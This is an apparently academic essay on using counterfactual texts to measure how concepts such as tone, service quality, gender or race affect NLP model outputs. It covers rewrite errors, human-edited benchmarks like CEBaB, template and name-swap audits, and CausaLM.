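Some errors vary in direction. For example, one rewrite may happen to contain a phrase that raises the score, and another a phrase that lowers it. If such errors average out to zero, they make the estimate of the average effect less precise but don't bias it. Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the uncertainty.

This protection disappears if the analyst drops the plus and minus signs before averaging. Suppose each rewrite has an error of +0.30 or −0.30, with equal probability:

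| True effect on every text | Measured changes | Average change | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.50 and −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0 | +0.30 and −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The average absolute change is 0.30 both for the concept that matters and for the one that doesn't, and more pairs would only make those two estimates more precise. If the errors were normally distributed, the two averages would differ, but a concept with no effect would still show an average absolute change of about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the errors.

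Absolute changes are still useful because signed changes can cancel out. If a concept raises half of the scores and lowers the other half by as much, its average effect is zero, although the model clearly relies on it. Toker and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity by adding up the absolute individual effects over all the classes it can predict. Their structural counterfactuals keep every random input fixed, so the score doesn't include this kind of noise, but it would if the same formula were applied to ordinary rewrites.

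To rank whole concepts by importance, Toker and colleagues average the effect of each change over the texts before taking absolute values. Averaging first would cancel most random errors, but it would also cancel real effects that differ in sign from text to text. An analyst who wants to keep those effects has to find out how large the random errors are, for instance by measuring how much harmless paraphrases change the output.

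A flip rate, the share of pairs where the model's decision changes, has the same weakness. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and the Black-named applicant in 443. These partly cancel in the average effect, but they add up to a flip rate of 5.8%. If the 443 were all due to chance, about as many of the 953 probably would be too, and most of the flips would have nothing to do with race. We can't tell from the counts, because the model might also have favoured Black-named applicants for some jobs and white-named applicants for others.

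Turning scores into decisions can convert noise into bias. Suppose the pass mark is 0.50, nine applications score 0.55 and one scores 0.45. If rewording moves each score up or down by 0.10 with equal probability, the expected average score stays the same, but the expected number of approvals falls from nine to five because more applications start just above the pass mark than just below it. An auditor comparing the original applications with the reworded ones could mistake this drop for an effect of the applicant's name.

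### When errors reverse a ranking

Often the analyst cares less about the size of an effect than about which of two concepts has the larger one. If the estimates have biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, then

$$\text{estimated gap}=\text{true gap}+(b_1-b_2)$$

Bias reverses the ranking of two concepts when it favours the weaker one by more than the true gap between their effects. In the typo example, the estimate for tone was 0.125 instead of 0.20, so a second concept, say formality, with a true effect of 0.15 and no bias would wrongly rank higher. If both estimates had the same bias of −0.075, the biases would cancel in the comparison and tone would still rank higher, 0.125 to 0.075.

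Failed edits shrink the estimated effect, so a concept that is hard to edit will tend to look unimportant. If edits fail more often for one concept than for another, that difference alone can reverse their ranking. For example, a true effect of 0.20 is estimated as 0.12 when edits succeed 60% of the time, while a true effect of 0.15 is estimated as about 0.14 when they succeed 95% of the time.

Random errors can also put two concepts in the wrong order, but larger samples make this less likely. If the true gap is 0.05 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.30, the chance of a wrong order is about 12% with 100 pairs per concept and about one in 10,000 with 1,000 pairs. If the biases are large enough to reverse the ranking, more data make the wrong order more likely.

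In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain models of time series, such as heart recordings, by changing learned features of a signal and observing the output. They prove that their estimates rank two effects correctly if the total error in each is less than half the true gap between the effects. Even if the larger effect is underestimated and the smaller one overestimated, the two errors then add up to less than the gap.

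On artificial signals with known effects, they report a total error of 0.066, against half a gap of 0.142. Even so, the rank correlation between true and estimated effects was 0.94 over 200 changes, so some of the effects were out of order. This is not surprising, because some of the 200 effects will be almost equal, and even a tiny error can swap them. The condition is also stricter than necessary for an average effect, because it limits the average absolute error, which includes random errors that would have cancelled.

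### Do approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts correctly?

Gat and colleagues appear to offer a much stronger guarantee. They call an explanation method *order-faithful* if, on average over datasets, it scores one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal concept effect. The scores needn't be accurate, so a method that doubled every effect would still be order-faithful. Their theorem states that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of changes.

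What the theorem means depends on Definition 1 in their appendix, which says what an approximate counterfactual is. For a text $x$ and a new value $c'$, it requires

$$f(\tilde{x}_{c'})=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ already has the value } c'\\ f(x^*_{c'})+\epsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with }\;\mathbb{E}[\epsilon]=0$$

The error $\epsilon$ is the same as $e_i$ above, but here its mean is zero by definition. The explanation score $S$ is the average of $f(\tilde{x}_{c'})-f(\tilde{x}_{c})$ over the dataset.

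The proof is short. The average score of the approximate counterfactuals is the average score of the exact ones plus the average error. Since the average error is zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}_{c'})]=\mathbb{E}[f(x^*_{c'})]+\mathbb{E}[\epsilon]=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c')]$$

The same holds for the value $c$. Subtracting one from the other shows that the expected value of $S$ equals the causal concept effect. A method that estimates every effect correctly on average must also order them correctly on average.

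The argument is valid, but the assumption that errors average zero does all the work. Without it, the last step gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\mathrm{CaCE}_f(c\to c')+b_{c'}-b_c$$

where $b_{c'}$ and $b_c$ are the mean errors over all texts, counting zero for those that need no rewrite. In the typo example, they are 0.025 for positive tone and 0.10 for negative tone, which again gives a bias of −0.075. Systematic off-target changes are precisely the kind of flaw that Definition 1 excludes. By that definition, the typo-fixing rewriter doesn't produce approximate counterfactuals at all, although most people would use the term for its output, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

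The definition also depends on the model under test, because it restricts the model's score rather than the text. A rewriter that fixes typos satisfies the definition for a model that ignores spelling but may violate it for a model that doesn't. The errors therefore have to be small or balanced for each model separately, even when the same texts are reused. Gat and colleagues count this reuse as an advantage of counterfactuals, because the texts don't depend on the model under test and one set can be used to compare many models.

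Toker and colleagues have since defined a score for order-faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On their three datasets, concept rankings based on counterfactuals written by a language model scored 0.77, 0.48 and 0.60 on average. These scores come from finite samples, whereas the theorem is about long-run averages, but they are too low to support the claim that real rewrites always rank concepts correctly.

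The theorem has a second half, about methods that use only the observed texts, their concept values and the model's outputs. For any data-generating process, Gat and colleagues show how to construct a slightly different one, and a different model, for which such a method gets a ranking wrong. Say that changing the service from bad to good raises a score by 0.30, and changing the food raises it by 0.20. Now add a hidden feature that is present in every bad-service review and in no other. The new model gives a bonus of 0.20 for bad service and a penalty of 0.20 for the hidden feature. In the observed reviews, the two always cancel, so the data look the same as before and the method still ranks service first. But an intervention that improves the service removes the bonus and leaves the penalty in place. The true effect of service is now only 0.10, less than that of food. (The published proof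 has the bonus and the penalty the wrong way round, which would widen the gap, but swapping them repairs the argument.)

This is a good reason not to rely on observed data alone. It shows that a misleading case always exists, but it doesn't show that such cases are common or that a particular set of flawed counterfactuals would rank the concepts better.

### Why averaging several counterfactuals helps only with noise

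The first half of the theorem does establish something useful, which is that individual rewrites needn't be accurate. If their errors are balanced, even crude rewrites give the right average effect, given enough pairs. It also explains why it helps to make several counterfactuals for each text. The error of the $k$-th rewrite of text $i$ can be split into two parts,

$$e_{ik}=b_i+u_{ik}$$

where $b_i$ is what all rewrites of that text have in common and $u_{ik}$ varies at random from one rewrite to the next. Averaging $K$ independent rewrites divides the variance of the random part by $K$ and leaves $b_i$ as it was. If the rewriter fixes the typos every time, ten rewrites contain the same error as one.

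Gat and colleagues tested this on CEBaB by measuring the distance between the estimated individual effects and those from human-written counterfactuals. Using ten rewrites instead of one reduced the average distance from 0.30 to 0.28 for ChatGPT with three worked examples in its prompt, and from 0.28 to 0.24 for a small model they had trained on human edits. If independent random errors in the rewrites were the only problem, the distance should have fallen to roughly a third of its original value. The rest of the distance must come from errors that the rewrites share, or from flaws in the human-written counterfactuals. These results don't show how much each contributes.

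Averaging over more matches can add bias, because each further match is less similar to the original text than the one before. For the best matching method that Gat and colleagues tested, the error began to rise again after about 20 matches.

Averaging over several rewrites is most clearly worthwhile when the target concept has mediators. A single rewrite of the message about the cough either removes the sore throat or keeps it, while several rewrites can include both outcomes. But if the rewriter produces these outcomes in the wrong proportions, adding more rewrites won't correct the error.

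## Counterfactuals written by people

Gat and colleagues judged their machine-written rewrites by how closely the results matched human-written ones. This comparison makes sense only if the human versions are good. A person who edits a review may also correct its spelling, change its tone or leave an old complaint in place, so human edits need checking too.

### Editing to train and test models

Much of the evidence about human edits comes from projects meant to train or test models, not to measure effects. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) wanted classifiers that did not rely on accidental patterns, such as the association between horror films and bad reviews. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to reverse the sentiment of film reviews. The workers had to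 make the new sentiment fit the whole text, keep the review coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes.

Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews. Each edit paid 65 cents and took about five minutes. The researchers read all the results, rejected about 2%, and kept one edit for each of 2,440 reviews. Some editors swapped adjectives or changed a score of 3 out of 10 to 8. Others made more inventive edits, such as changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Two people editing the same review mostly changed different words. On average, both had changed only 25.5% of the positions that either had changed, and 16.2% in the longest reviews.

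The other task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Workers edited one of the two sentences to make each of the other two answers correct, and three different workers checked every edit. This gave 9,064 edited examples from 2,266 originals.

A small neural network trained on 1,707 of the original film reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the edited ones. Training on both original and edited reviews raised these figures to 81.5% and 92.0%. BERT's accuracy fell less after training on originals alone, from 87.4% on original reviews to 82.2% on edited ones.

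Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used experts instead, usually the people who had built the dataset. A *contrast set* is a group of small edits to one test example, most of which change the correct answer. The team wrote 5,856 edits for ten datasets, and each edit usually took one to three minutes. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original film reviews to 84.2% on 488 edited ones. On DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 on the original examples to 54.2 on 947 edited ones.

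To check whether the edits were confusing, the researchers took four of the tests themselves, and none of them answered questions they had written. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a test about who or what a phrase refers to.

These drops in accuracy show, without measuring an effect size, that a model's answer often doesn't change when it should. Experts chose these edits to test something important.

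The people who edited examples for contrast sets worked without seeing any model's output, because seeing it would have biased their edits towards that model's quirks. The rule also applies to effect studies, where the risk is greater because an editor who can see the score may keep editing until it changes.

### CEBaB: 2,299 reviews and 12,790 edits

CEBaB, the restaurant benchmark, was built to measure effects. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants, all from 2010. In early 2022, 183 workers edited them for 25 cents per edit. They made between five and six edits per review on average, bringing the total to 15,089 texts.

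Each edit was meant to make one aspect of the review (food, service, ambiance or noise level) positive, negative or unknown. "Unknown" means a reader can't tell what the diner thought of that aspect. Editors were to write the review as it would have read if only that part of the evening had been different.

Other workers then labelled the aspects, with five workers per text. An aspect counted as positive, negative or unknown if at least three of the five agreed. Five workers also gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. Abraham and colleagues report that the majority label matched the edit's goal for 99% of the edits, and that 88% of the texts had a majority star rating.

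The star ratings let researchers compare a model with human readers on the same pairs. Changing the food from negative to positive raised readers' ratings by 1.84 stars and BERT's by 1.90. For service, readers' ratings rose by only 0.98 stars, while BERT's rose by 1.42. An accidental change in an edit can affect both increases, so the gap between them is probably better evidence that BERT overreacts to service than BERT's increase alone.

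### What the labels check

The labels cover four aspects of a meal. They say nothing about length, tone, amount of detail, spelling or price. A lightly cleaned copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows what can slip through:

| Original | Edit | Goal | Median rating | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Food was overpriced and bland" | "Food was cheap and tasty" | positive food | 2 → 3 | price |
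| "We loved our lunch at Chops." | "We hated our lunch at Chops." | negative food | 5 → 1 | verdict on the whole visit |
| "food and the service is always consistant" | "food and the service is always consistently bad" | negative service | 5 → 1 | food and spelling |

In the lunch review, the next sentence also changed, from praise of the "food selection and presentation" to disappointment. Another worker, who was asked to make the ambiance negative, wrote that they "loved" the lunch but that the food selection and presentation was "not that good", and that version got three stars. The two criticisms are worded slightly differently, but much of the four-star drop in the table probably comes from the word "hated".

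"Hated" could be right when estimating the total effect of the food, but it is an off-target change when estimating the direct effect. The labels don't record which effect the editor had in mind.

The third row has a bigger problem, because the edited review says that both the food and the service are bad, but its food label is still "positive". The first 100 texts in the Hugging Face copy include 83 edits, and in every one of them the three aspects that the editor wasn't asked to change have the same labels as in the original. Two of the edits have identical text: "No host to welcome us. Very unorganized with staff and order." Their noise labels differ, though, with "unknown" where the goal was to hide the noise and "negative" where the goal was to hide the ambiance.

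So the dataset's creators seem to have copied the labels of the other aspects from the original. If so, the labels can be used to check whether an edit changed its target, but not whether it left the other three aspects unchanged.

The 99% figure also looks too high. In 15 of those 83 edits, the label for the target aspect doesn't match the edit's goal, including 8 of the 25 edits meant to hide an aspect. These texts come from the training portion, where Abraham and colleagues put all the groups with disputed labels, so other portions may be cleaner. But a 1% failure rate would mean only about 130 failures in the entire dataset. By the paper's counts, 1.4% of aspect labels have no majority, so the 99% may be the share of labels on which a majority agreed.

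An analyst can work around failed edits by selecting pairs by their labels instead of their goals. CEBaB's official *edit pairs*, for example, are two texts from the same original whose labels differ for only one aspect. Copied labels are harder to work around, because two texts can differ in two aspects even when their labels differ for only one.

### Are the edits minimal?

Abraham and colleagues counted how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original into the edit, and divided that number by the length of the longer text. The resulting distances cluster around 0.28 and 0.77. They conclude that workers made non-trivial changes and often had to make substantial ones.

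Most of these reviews are short, so a distance of 0.77 doesn't necessarily mean that an edit was larger than it needed to be. Hiding the food in the lunch review means deleting its second sentence, which is 65% of the characters. No smaller edit would work, and even this one wasn't enough, because a majority of the labellers still thought that "We loved our lunch at Chops" was positive about the food. A distance near 0.77 could therefore come from a necessary deletion, an added sentence or a needless rewrite.

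Small distances can also mislead. One edit pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of the 37 characters differ, a distance of 0.08. Three of five labellers thought the ambiance was negative in the first text, and three of five thought it was unknown in the second, so the pair counts as a change in ambiance. The rating goes from one star to five.

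Edit distance is useful for finding pairs to read, especially when comparing edits that have the same goal and start from reviews of similar length. But it can't show whether an edit changed only the target concept.

### Do editors leave traces?

People tend to edit in similar ways, and a model can learn to recognise the results. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited film reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model under test may therefore respond to signs of editing, although this result doesn't show that it does.

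In CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues looked for individual habits and found that the text gives almost no clue to which worker wrote it. They also compared 176 pairs in which the same review was edited twice with the same goal, and most pairs differed by at most one star in their majority rating. The first result is reassuring about differences between workers, and the second gives some idea of the random error from using one editor rather than another. Neither would reveal habits or errors that all the workers share.

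Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show why more data doesn't remove a shared habit. Suppose a word has no real connection to sentiment, but when people find it in a negative text, they discard the text with probability $r$ and start again. The share of texts with that word that are positive is then

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{word})=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With $r=0.5$, that is two thirds instead of a half. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves it at two thirds and only makes the pattern easier to detect.

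Their statistical test for such patterns can be adapted to edits. If half the edits go in each direction and editors have no habits, they should add a given word about as often as they remove it. Suppose they add "but" 120 times and remove it 40 times. The share of additions is 0.75, and

$$z=\frac{0.75-0.5}{\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5/160}}\approx 6.3$$

A strict correction for testing 28,000 different words raises the threshold to only about 5, so "but" would still be a clear trace. The analyst could then check whether adding "but" to unedited reviews changes the model's output.

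### Why edited data often fails to improve training

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the edited inference examples were worth collecting. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, separately on three sets: 8,300 originals and edits combined, 8,300 ordinary examples, and the 1,700 originals alone. They evaluated each trained model on MNLI, a collection of similar problems from more varied sources.

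Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the edited set did no better than the ordinary set of the same size. On a test that added the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, training with the edits gave worse results than training on the originals alone or on the ordinary set. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary set.

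For an effect estimate, this lack of variety is mostly an advantage. Texts in a pair should share nearly all their words, because that holds the other features constant. But the analyst can't treat every pair as independent evidence. Suppose five pairs come from each review, and the measured effects within a review have a correlation of 0.5. Then 10,000 pairs give about as much precision as 3,333 independent ones, and a confidence interval that assumes independence will be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7.

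*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for the poor results. For example, negation and numbers might both be able to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, but editors might always use negation. The numbers then stay the same while the correct answer changes, so in the training data they appear as irrelevant as any accidental feature. In a simplified mathematical version, Joshi and He prove that training with edits does more harm than good if the cues that editors change account for less than about 77% of the total strength of the genuine cues.

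They then sorted the human edits into six types and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. When trained on edits that only inserted words, the model had an accuracy of 79.3% on new insertions, but 67.8% on word replacements and 55.0% on negations. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples scored 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% on the same tests. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they mixed more types of edit into a training set of fixed size.

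Estimating an effect doesn't involve training the model under test, so the edits can't make it ignore numbers. But the estimate covers only the wordings that editors use, and Joshi and He's inference data had 2,760 examples of replaced phrases but only 200 of negation.

The edits also increased the share of contradictions among sentences with a negation word, where contradiction was already the most common class. On test examples where a negation word was present but the answer was not "contradiction", training with edits reduced accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on one set and from 63.3% to 55.7% on another. If the model under test has also learned to associate negation words with contradiction, an edit that adds "not" will change its output both through the new meaning and through the word itself.

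*Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for hate speech. Models trained on edited data wrongly flagged more harmless uses of gendered and identity terms than models trained on the originals. More diverse edits reduced the problem. An analyst measuring the effect of sexism should therefore check whether the edits also remove words such as "women", because the model may react to the word rather than the sexism.

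### When edited data helps

Kaushik and colleagues got better results outside the original dataset by training on edited reviews. With 3,400 training reviews, half of them edited, BERT classified 85.1% of Amazon reviews correctly, against 80.0% with the same number of unedited reviews. Its accuracy also rose from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. In natural language inference, Joshi and He found that edits helped with fewer than about 2,000 examples. Stronger models seem to benefit less from the edits. On MNLI, training with edits barely changed BERT's accuracy (60.2%, against 59.7% without them) and lowered RoBERTa's (70.0%, against 73.8%).

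A follow-up paper, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), defends the edits by comparing the effect of adding noise to the words editors changed with the effect of adding it elsewhere. According to Joshi and He's summary, noise in the edited words hurt performance more. This suggests that editors find words that matter for the label, which an effect estimate also requires.

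The words that editors leave unchanged can also reveal the original sentiment. When Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, three of their five models could still predict that sentiment with 58% to 60% accuracy. Some of the remaining clues, such as a film's genre, should stay the same in the counterfactual, but others may be praise or complaints that the editor should have changed.

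Training and measurement can require opposite kinds of edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) deliberately allowed larger changes, and in some settings their automatically generated reviews were better for training than human edits. But those larger changes would make it harder to measure what caused the model's output to change.

### What to tell editors

The edit that changes the fewest words can differ from the one that changes the fewest concepts, so telling people to "make as few changes as possible" is not enough. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) includes an instruction, with examples, for removing sexism from messages. In one example, the writer of the original message finds it "weird" when girls have ugly handwriting or boys have good handwriting. The paper rejects a version about "people" with ugly handwriting because it alters too many words, and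 recommends "I find it nice when girls have beautiful handwriting", followed by the same about boys. The recommended edit keeps more of the sentence but turns a complaint into a compliment. A study that used it to measure how a model responds to sexism would mix the effect of sexism with the effect of sentiment.

A better instruction lists the features to keep. To measure the direct effect of service on a restaurant rating, for example, editors could be told, "Make the service good. Keep everything the review reports about food, price, noise and decor, keep the overall verdict, and leave spelling mistakes as they are." To measure the total effect, editors should be free to change the verdict where the diner plausibly would have. They also need examples of several ways to make the change, because most of them may copy the example if they see only one.

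Testing editors before hiring them is worthwhile. A study for *CORE* (2022) required workers to have completed 1,000 approved tasks, but the quality was still poor when they edited using suggested sentences, so the researchers replaced them with computer science graduate students. Abraham and colleagues used workers who had already done well on their earlier projects.

### What to have labelled

Labellers should judge the target concept and every concept that was supposed to stay fixed, in both the original and the edited text, without knowing which is which. Labels copied from the original can't show whether the edit changed other concepts. The labellers should also be different people from the editors. In CEBaB, workers labelled texts they had edited themselves in 642 cases, though removing those labels changed only 24 majority labels.

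It also helps to ask separately whether an edit succeeded, whether it is plausible and whether it is minimal, because a single question about quality could hide differences between the three. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) asked all three questions about automatic edits meant to make a paper's reasoning unsound. Annotators judged that 90.2% of the edits succeeded and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal.

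### When to compare two edits with each other

If editors also correct the spelling whenever they change the concept, in whichever direction, then comparing an edit with its original includes the effect of the corrected spelling. Comparing two edits of the same original largely cancels that effect. CEBaB's edit pairs include both kinds of comparison.

Comparing two edits makes most sense when the original doesn't mention the concept. For example, one review in the Hugging Face sample didn't mention noise. One editor added that the place was "quiet and peaceful", and another that it was "very loud inside". Comparing either edit with the original would mix the effect of noise with the effect of a longer review, which comparing the two edits largely avoids. If the original already complains about the service, the analyst can get a second edit by asking someone to reword the complaint without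 making it milder.

Traces that differ between the two edits don't cancel, for example when one editor adds a sentence and the other deletes one. A second edit also adds its own random error, which doubles the variance due to editing if the two errors are independent and equally large. When editors have left the rest of the text exactly as it was, typos included, comparing the edit with the original is better.

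## Counterfactuals made from templates and word swaps

A program that replaces one word leaves the rest of the text unchanged, including any typos. Researchers use such programs to fill the slots in a template, such as "[PERSON] feels [EMOTION]", from lists of words, or to swap paired words throughout real texts, such as "he" for "she" and "son" for "daughter". Ten templates, 20 emotion words and two groups of 40 names each produce 16,000 sentences with very little work.

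The analyst also knows exactly which words differ within a pair. With a template, the analyst knows the data-generating process because they wrote it. If that process picks the template, the emotion and the name separately, swapping the name gives exactly the sentence it would have produced with the other name. Template pairs can therefore serve as a reference for testing other methods.

### CausaLM and its reference data

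Feder and colleagues built such a reference for CausaLM from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 sentences that Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad had made from 11 templates. A classifier trained on sentences this short could memorise which emotion word goes with which mood, so Feder and colleagues added phrases about places, relatives and times of day, some uninformative sentences, and emotion words that fit more than one mood. This gave 33,738 sentences from 42 templates.

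They then made two counterfactuals for each sentence. For "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", one replaced "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he", and the other replaced "Sara" with "Nia", a name from the list of African American names. They trained a BERT classifier to recognise the mood, and took the average absolute change in its probabilities after a swap as the true effect.

CausaLM estimates the same effect without using the swapped sentences. To measure the effect of gender, the researchers further train a copy of BERT on predicting the person's gender, but reverse the training signal so that the copy loses this information. They also train the copy to predict race, this time normally, so that it keeps that information. They then compare the outputs of two classifiers, one built on the original BERT and one on the altered copy.

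They repeated the test with names assigned so that gender or race had no link, a weak link or a strong link with the mood:

| Concept | Link with mood | Effect from swapped pairs | CausaLM's estimate | Difference between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 |
| Gender | weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| Gender | strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| Race | none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
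| Race | weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Race | strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 |

CausaLM came closer to the true effect than the group averages did in all six cases, with errors below 0.04. Errors of that size still matter when the effect is small. Its first estimate for race was more than three times the true value, and its estimate fell from the first race experiment to the second although the true effect rose. Another method, which erases a concept without protecting the others, did far worse, estimating 0.591 for race where the counterfactual pairs gave 0.014.

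The reference has a weakness too, because it ignores the direction of each change, so any difference between two individual names adds to it. Replacing Sara with another white woman's name would probably also change the probabilities a little, so the 0.014 for race could come entirely from differences between individual names. Swapping names within the same group would show how large those differences are.

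Feder and colleagues also deleted all the adjectives from a set of reviews, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". This changed a sentiment classifier's probabilities by 0.397 on average, and CausaLM's estimate was 0.385. But the same rule turns "The soup was cold" into "The soup was", so some of the change may come from broken grammar, a risk that Feder and colleagues acknowledge. Swaps work best for concepts that a few replaceable words express. Changing a review's topic would mean rewriting the whole text, so the researchers made no counterfactuals for topic.

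### What else does a name tell the model?

Audits usually signal race through names, but names also hint at class and age. "Dorothy" suggests an older applicant than "Madison". Names also differ in familiarity, since a model may have seen one name in millions of texts and another in a few hundred.

In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked survey respondents what race they associated with various names. They were more likely to see DaShawn and Tanisha as Black than Jalen and Nia. Less educated Black mothers more often choose the first two names, and highly educated Black mothers more often choose the other two. The names that signal race most clearly therefore tend to signal class too, but an auditor who avoids them may find no gap because the racial signal was too weak. Nia, which replaces Sara in the CausaLM example, is one of the weaker signals,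 at least for human readers.

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan report little evidence that employers in their résumé experiment inferred social class from the names. A language model, however, may have learned different associations with those names.

An invented example shows how much class could matter. Suppose a hiring model scores an application 70 out of 100, then subtracts 2 points if the name suggests a Black applicant and 3 points if it suggests a working-class background. In the auditor's lists, 20% of the white names and 70% of the Black names suggest a working-class background.

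| Names | Score with white names | Score with Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Working-class | 67 | 65 | 2 |
| All names on the auditor's lists | 69.4 | 65.9 | 3.5 |

The audit finds a gap of 3.5 points, 1.5 of which come from class. Comparing names of the same class leaves the 2 points due to the racial signal.

Now suppose the model recognises middle-class Black names as Black only half the time. The average score for these names rises to 69, and the gap in the first row shrinks to 1. The auditor might conclude that the model treats middle-class Black applicants more fairly, when it has only failed to recognise half of their names as Black.

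If the lists match the names of real applicants, 3.5 points is still the average disadvantage that comes with having a Black applicant's name, but it isn't the effect of the racial signal alone.

The effect of changing a name can also depend on the rest of the application. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a better résumé increased callbacks more for white names than for Black ones, so the gap was wider among strong candidates. A template that gives every applicant the same qualifications would not show this difference.

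### Swaps that break the sentence

A program that swaps gendered words using only one replacement for each will get some sentences wrong, because "her" should become "his" in "her son" but "him" in "I met her". A swap can also be grammatical but make little sense, as when "She is eight months pregnant" becomes "He is eight months pregnant". The model's output may then change both because the sentence is odd and because the person's gender is different.

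Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, looked for faulty pairs in four stereotype benchmarks. They labelled all 120 templates in one benchmark, Winogender, and random samples from the others. They found none of the problems on their list in 58% of the Winogender templates and in 22% and 38% of the samples from the two parts of WinoBias. Researchers wrote the sentences in both of these benchmarks, and the pairs differ by a pronoun. In CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which online workers wrote with more freedom, between 0% and 6% of the samples had none of the problems.

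Some of the listed problems concern the definition of a stereotype, as with a pair about a Scottish and an American racehorse. Such a pair might still be a valid counterfactual for another purpose. But spelling and grammar were only a small part of the problem. Ignoring basic errors of this kind would raise the share of acceptable pairs in CrowS-Pairs only from 3% to 7%.

Other faults would distort almost any measurement. In one pair, Vince is either poor or rich, "so he had very little money". A model should give the second version a low probability because being rich contradicts having very little money. Another pair, meant to test attitudes to disability, has a construction worker's wheelbarrow or wheelchair stuck in gravel, but "wheelbarrow" appears near "construction" and "gravel" far more often anyway. In a third, a prisoner is named either Julius or Tom, and Blodgett and colleagues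 point out that nobody had tested whether these names reliably signal race.

Word frequency is a particular problem when a benchmark compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, because a rare word lowers the probability of the whole sentence. CrowS-Pairs reduces this problem by scoring only the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ. If the sentences differ only in "wheelchair" and "wheelbarrow", this removes the effect of "wheelchair" being rare, but shared words such as "construction" and "gravel" are still more probable alongside "wheelbarrow".

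### Naming the group outright

An analyst can avoid the ambiguity of names by stating the group in the sentence. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, tested this approach with labels for six racial groups. Their three sets of templates produced 3,300, 5,555 and 48,840 sentences. The largest set consists of job descriptions from Wikipedia with a label added, as in "A white cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics."

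The researchers trained language models from several families to classify sentences as negative, neutral or positive, with five training runs per model. On the smallest set, most models wrongly labelled sentences about White people as negative more often than the average across groups. On that set and the job descriptions, every model wrongly labelled these sentences as positive less often than average. The results on the remaining set were similar but weaker. The pattern also appeared in most settings when the researchers prompted six models for the sentiment without training them for the task.

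Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that this reflects real bias against white people. They attribute it to *markedness*, the habit of leaving the expected case unstated. American texts often mention that a chief executive is female or Black, but seldom that one is male or white, so "a white CEO" is an unusual phrase. Consistent with this, they found similar patterns for "heterosexual" and for male terms. They haven't tested the explanation directly, which would require training a model from scratch on text that always states people's race. Another possibility is that texts that mention whiteness often discuss racism, and that the models have learned this negative association. In either case, we can learn little from the result about how a model treats the many white people whose race a text never mentions.

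The result may also depend on very few words. The smallest set has 300 sentences about White people, 600 about African Americans and 900 about American Indians, and the other two sets have the same proportions. This suggests that the researchers used one label for the first group, two for the second and three for the third. If so, the finding about White people comes from a single word. The confidence intervals reflect differences between training runs, so they don't show whether "Caucasian" would have given the same result.

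Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, also testing the sentence without a label. Suppose a model gives a positive score of 0.70 to a sentence about "a CEO", 0.60 if it is "a white CEO" and 0.62 if it is "a Black CEO". Comparing only the two labelled sentences suggests a slight bias against white people. Including the unlabelled sentence shows that adding either label lowers the score by at least 0.08, much more than the 0.02 difference between the two labels.

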